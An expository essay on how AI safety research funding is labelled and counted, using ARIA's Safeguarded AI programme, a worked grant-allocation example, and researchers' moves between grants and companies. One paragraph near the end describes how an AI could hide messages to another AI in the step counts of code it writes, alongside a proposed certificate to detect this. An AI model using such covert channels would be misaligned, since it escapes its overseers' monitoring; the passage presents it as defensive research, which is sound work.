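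A large programme can also attract other funders. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) raised the possibility of co-funding and coordinated funding with partners abroad. Some donors acted earlier. Atlas Computing formed in October 2023, four months before ARIA published its first thesis, to build prototypes and a wider community around Dalrymple's plans. It raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risks, and the technology company Protocol Labs. Atlas's chief executive, Evan Miyazono, had led research at Protocol Labs, so personal connections may have mattered as much as the label.

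Funders who look for neglected areas, by contrast, are less drawn to an area once others fund it. In 2023 ARIA described the mathematics of safe AI as "important, underserved". After ARIA committed £59 million to it, another funder could use the same reasoning to fund something else.

### A £20 million portfolio

In this invented example, a funder has £20 million to divide among four areas of AI safety that it considers equally important. Other funders have committed £6 million to verification and explicit world models, £15 million to controlling untrusted AI, £30 million to interpretability and £40 million to testing models for dangerous abilities. The funder also has to decide whether to count a separate £59 million verification programme, the same size as ARIA's, as safety spending.

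The funder assumes that each doubling of the money in an area brings the same benefit. The benefit of *x* pounds therefore grows like log *x*, and the value of one more pound is proportional to 1/*x*. An extra pound then does nearly 11 times as much good in an area with £6 million as in one with £65 million. The best policy is therefore to fund the least-funded area until it catches up with the next, and then to raise both together.

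If the funder leaves the programme out, verification has the least funding. The first £9 million brings it level with control, and the two areas share the remaining £11 million equally. If the funder includes the programme, verification has the most funding. Control then gets £15 million to bring it level with interpretability, and those two share the last £5 million.

| Area | Money from others | Grant if the programme doesn't count | Grant if it does |
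| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and explicit world models | £6 million or £65 million | £14.5 million | £0 |
| Control of untrusted AI | £15 million | £5.5 million | £17.5 million |
| Interpretability | £30 million | £0 | £2.5 million |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | £40 million | £0 | £0 |

One labelling decision therefore moves nearly three-quarters of the funder's budget out of verification. Counting 30% of the programme would leave about £5.7 million for verification, and counting 45% or more would leave nothing.

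A funder's strong view about what works can outweigh the count. Even after including the whole programme, the funder would give verification some money if it considered the area more than twice as important as each of the others. The label matters most to funders who have no such view and choose areas by how neglected they are.

### What broad and narrow counts get wrong

Broad counting makes the field look better funded than it is. In the example, including the programme raises the total for all four areas from £91 million to £150 million, although control, interpretability and testing have no more money than before. A donor who saw only the total might conclude that AI safety needed less funding.

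Even within verification, a large budget doesn't mean that any particular problem is funded. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (July 2025) asked a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI for problems to present at a conference. Quinn Dougherty, who works on tools for AI-written proofs, replied that ARIA's thesis contained many, but that it was unclear which ones ARIA's teams were working on and "which ones need help". A funder looking at total spending would have little chance of finding gaps that a specialist couldn't identify.

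Dougherty had wanted to build toy gatekeepers in the video game Minecraft, so that some people could practise writing specifications and reading proofs while others tried to break the guarantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund turned the project down. Dougherty gave no reason for the refusal, so blaming ARIA's budget would be a guess, but a broad count of AI safety work can make this kind of prototype look unnecessary.

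Narrow counting, by contrast, hides useful work and the people who do it. The funder in the example might spend part of its £14.5 million on tools that the uncounted programme was already building, and might overlook researchers it would want to hire or consult. Theorem, the company that helped Anthropic verify open-source libraries, describes itself to recruits as "an AI and programming languages research lab" in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem*. A search for safety organisations could easily miss it, although ARIA has given it a grant under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI".

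### Where the category theorists went

No one has systematically studied what happens to people who take AI safety funding for world-model or formal-methods research. The evidence consists of grant lists, newsletters and blog posts, which overrepresent people who write about their work or have friends who do.

The mathematician John Baez, one such friend, wrote in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". Three of them, Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch, worked at the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. They won an ARIA grant and were moving to Britain in February 2025 to work at a new branch, Topos UK. By August, ARIA was providing most of the branch's funding, according to Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025).

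The grant changed where these three worked and who paid them, but it seems to have changed their mathematics much less. Myers's theory of how to build large systems from smaller parts drew on mathematics that Baez's team uses to model epidemics. ARIA's money also probably expanded an existing interest in AI safety. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes a May 2021 meeting on category theory and AI safety, which grew out of exchanges with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

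Matteo Capucci, who leads another ARIA project, wrote in a comment on Baez's August post: "At the end of the day, we are doing next-gen control theory". Capucci wrote that much of the work consisted of combining existing methods, and that the innovation was in doing it all at once. Capucci also thought that category theorists work at too abstract a level to rule out harmful uses, so the best they can do is present their work in ways that encourage good uses and be politically active. On this view, changing how the work is described is one of the few things a theorist can do for safety. That is reasonable for a mathematician, but it makes a project's stated purpose weak evidence of how the mathematics will be used.

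The ARIA money supported both old and new research by the philosopher David Corfield. In February 2025 Corfield wrote of finally working on an idea from several years earlier, about the kinds of inference described by the philosopher Charles Peirce. Corfield had also been learning from other ARIA teams, including about the mathematics of amortised cost, and is an author of the 2026 paper that analyses the cost of a queue. The safety label changed Corfield's research in this second case, but the new subject is no closer to AI than the old one.

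Probabilistic programming shows a similar continuity. Ohad Kammar's ARIA project aimed to design a language based on quasi-Borel spaces, a mathematical structure that earlier work had introduced for probabilistic programs. ARIA now lists the project as closed, and it is unclear where its members went next. Sam Staton, who leads an ARIA theory project on probability, also shares a small ARIA seed grant for using a machine-learning method to write probabilistic programs. Judging by the titles, Staton's work has moved closer to AI, and both projects received safety funding.

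Whether all this is good for safety depends partly on what these people would otherwise have done. A commenter argued that people who aim at safety are more likely to achieve it than people who aim at capabilities. Baez agreed that category theorists should sooner work on safeguarded AI than on making AI more powerful, but pointed out that they could also stay out of AI and, for example, develop measures of biodiversity. Baez had chosen not to join the programme, though it uses some of Baez's mathematics.

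Companies were willing to pay for the same skills. The investor Vinod Khosla put $32 million into Symbolica, a start-up that wanted to get past the limits of deep learning and hired several category theorists. By February 2025, one of them, Neil Ghani, was working with the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a nonprofit with ARIA support. Baez doesn't say why Ghani moved, so this is at most a possible example of safety money drawing someone away from capabilities work.

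### Proof engineers between grants and investors

Verification researchers have moved between safety grants and commercial money without changing their subject much. Jason Gross wrote his MIT PhD on verified cryptography, as part of a project that took about 15 person-years and now helps protect trillions of internet connections a day. Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* (2025) reports that Atlas hired Gross for the ten months of a grant to develop specification tools. Miyazono had not yet named the funder, but the purpose matches the grant from Schmidt Sciences, so this was probably safety money.

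Gross also founded Theorem with Rajashree Agrawal, a machine-learning engineer. The company went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in spring 2025, so the two jobs may have overlapped. Khosla's firm later led a $6 million investment in Theorem, which then had four employees, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. Gross still works on proving code correct, but AI now writes the proofs. The stated purpose of the work has also grown. Gross argues that unless checking AI's work takes far fewer resources, "we will end up deploying systems we don't control".

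SFBench, one of Theorem's projects, has been presented both as an ARIA seed project and, in VentureBeat, as a demonstration of Theorem's product. Theorem shares the seed project with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI. In the demonstration, the AI translated 1,276 problems from one proof assistant, Rocq, into another, Lean, and proved that each translation was equivalent to the original. Theorem estimates that this would otherwise have taken about 2.7 person-years.

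Theorem would probably exist without safety grants, though SFBench might not. ARIA's seed grants are worth at most £500,000, and investors put roughly ten times that into Theorem. The company also has paying work. For one customer, it turned a 1,500-page specification into 16,000 lines of code. Nobody at the customer reviewed the code by hand; they relied on a much shorter specification and an automatic comparison of the code with it. Theorem advertises salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for experienced staff, and one year's salary at the top of that range would use up more than half of ARIA's largest seed grant.

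Atlas Computing changed more than Gross did. Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* (2024) described a plan to popularise "provable safety properties" and draw research away from risky capabilities. Atlas also wanted to ease shortages of money, talent and jobs in formal verification. At the start of 2025, it was moving its work on hardware safeguards into a separate company, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August, its new strategy was to list important, neglected problems in AI and make it easier for specialists to start work on solutions at companies, nonprofits or think tanks.

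Miyazono kept working on verification, but much of that work moved to Convergent Research, another nonprofit, where Miyazono had become a research fellow and thought the projects would fit better. In November Miyazono was hiring for the new strategy, but Atlas had also just organised a meeting of formal-methods and machine-learning researchers. A survey that counted by organisation might show verification work disappearing from Atlas, even though Miyazono was still doing it with a second employer.

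Some programming-language research would change the substance of almost anyone's work if they took it up. Dougherty suggests studying how an AI could hide messages in the code it writes. Two programs can return the same answers but take different numbers of steps, and another AI could read the difference as a message. Dougherty sketched a certificate showing that two programs agree in their results, symbols, steps and unused inputs. It may not be practical, and it wouldn't catch a message written openly in a variable name. But researchers working on this problem have to treat the program's author as untrustworthy, which they don't have to do when analysing the computing resources a queue uses.

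### From safety research into security

Nora Ammann moved from AI safety into proof tools and then cybersecurity. Ammann had co-founded PIBBSS and led it since 2021, bringing together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study intelligent behaviour. Ammann wrote in *New Executive Team and Board* of not having considered leaving until Dalrymple encouraged an application to ARIA. This is the best-documented case of the programme changing a career.

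Ammann's post as director is temporary. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and then return to their fields.

Ammann also leads a fellowship stream at MATS, the safety training programme. MATS's *Nora Ammann* lists the stream's focus as "Founding and Field-Building" and describes Ammann's work as AI assurance and "civilisational resilience", from secure chips to agreements between parties that don't trust each other. A fellow who came to work on secure chips would enter the field as a safety researcher. If they later did the same work for a chip manufacturer, most headcounts would record them as leaving AI safety.

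### What happened to teams when ARIA changed course

A researcher can keep a grant after the funder drops the plan the research was meant to serve. In November 2025, eight days before ARIA announced its change of direction, Baez wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that all but a few teams of category theorists "have been cut off from the main project". He said Myers was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, a huge job, but the teams that were cut off could now "do whatever they want".

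Baez wasn't part of the programme and apologised for any errors, but his account is compatible with what ARIA has published, since ARIA left the tooling teams' contracts alone and most theory projects remained active. Most likely, the teams kept their money but were no longer part of the plan. If so, category theorists were free to follow their own interests on an AI safety grant, and people who classify research by funder would have had no reason to notice the change.

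The teams that stayed in the main project got more practical jobs. According to Azimuth, Amar Hadzihasanovic would help Lynch and others build software for programming with category theory, after a grant for the theory of Petri nets (diagrams of how a system moves between states). Jade Master would build Petri nets as an example application. Master had led GLAIVE's ARIA project, which is now closed, so a grant can end without its leader leaving the main project.

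ARIA closed "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", a theory project that Vanessa Kosoy led from an organisation called ALTER, but it lists a seed grant to Kosoy at another organisation, CORAL, for a "Learning-theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda". Judging by the titles, the research continued under a new grant and a new employer, so counting the closed project as a departure would be wrong here too.

Applicants had less protection than existing grant holders. For the £18 million machine-learning award that it later cancelled, ARIA offered to fund one or two full-time staff on each of up to five teams for three and a half months to write a full proposal, or up to 35 person-months in total (*TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation*, 2025). Other applicants could enter until 17 August 2025 but without this funding, according to Tech Nation's *Phase 1 Safeguarded AI Programme*. ARIA stopped the competition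 shortly before final applications were due, so the late entrants had planned at their own expense. What became of their proposals isn't publicly known.

Nobody seems to have lost money when ARIA replaced the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI" in August 2026. The seven theory projects now marked as closed were already marked that way in a copy of ARIA's project list from before the change. In *Opportunity spaces*, ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, explained the new headings in general terms, saying that ARIA now wants to name its areas after the result it hopes for instead of a discipline or technique. That would explain why ARIA dropped "Mathematics", though safe AI is also a result.

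The new headings could still affect who gets funding later. New programme directors used to spend their first months defining their own area, but ARIA now expects them to start from seven areas it has already chosen. None of the seven has "AI safety" in its name. ARIA says the old heading's full remit continues, for both future programmes and seed grants. Its next directors start in May 2027, and their first programmes will be a better test of that promise than any list of existing grants.
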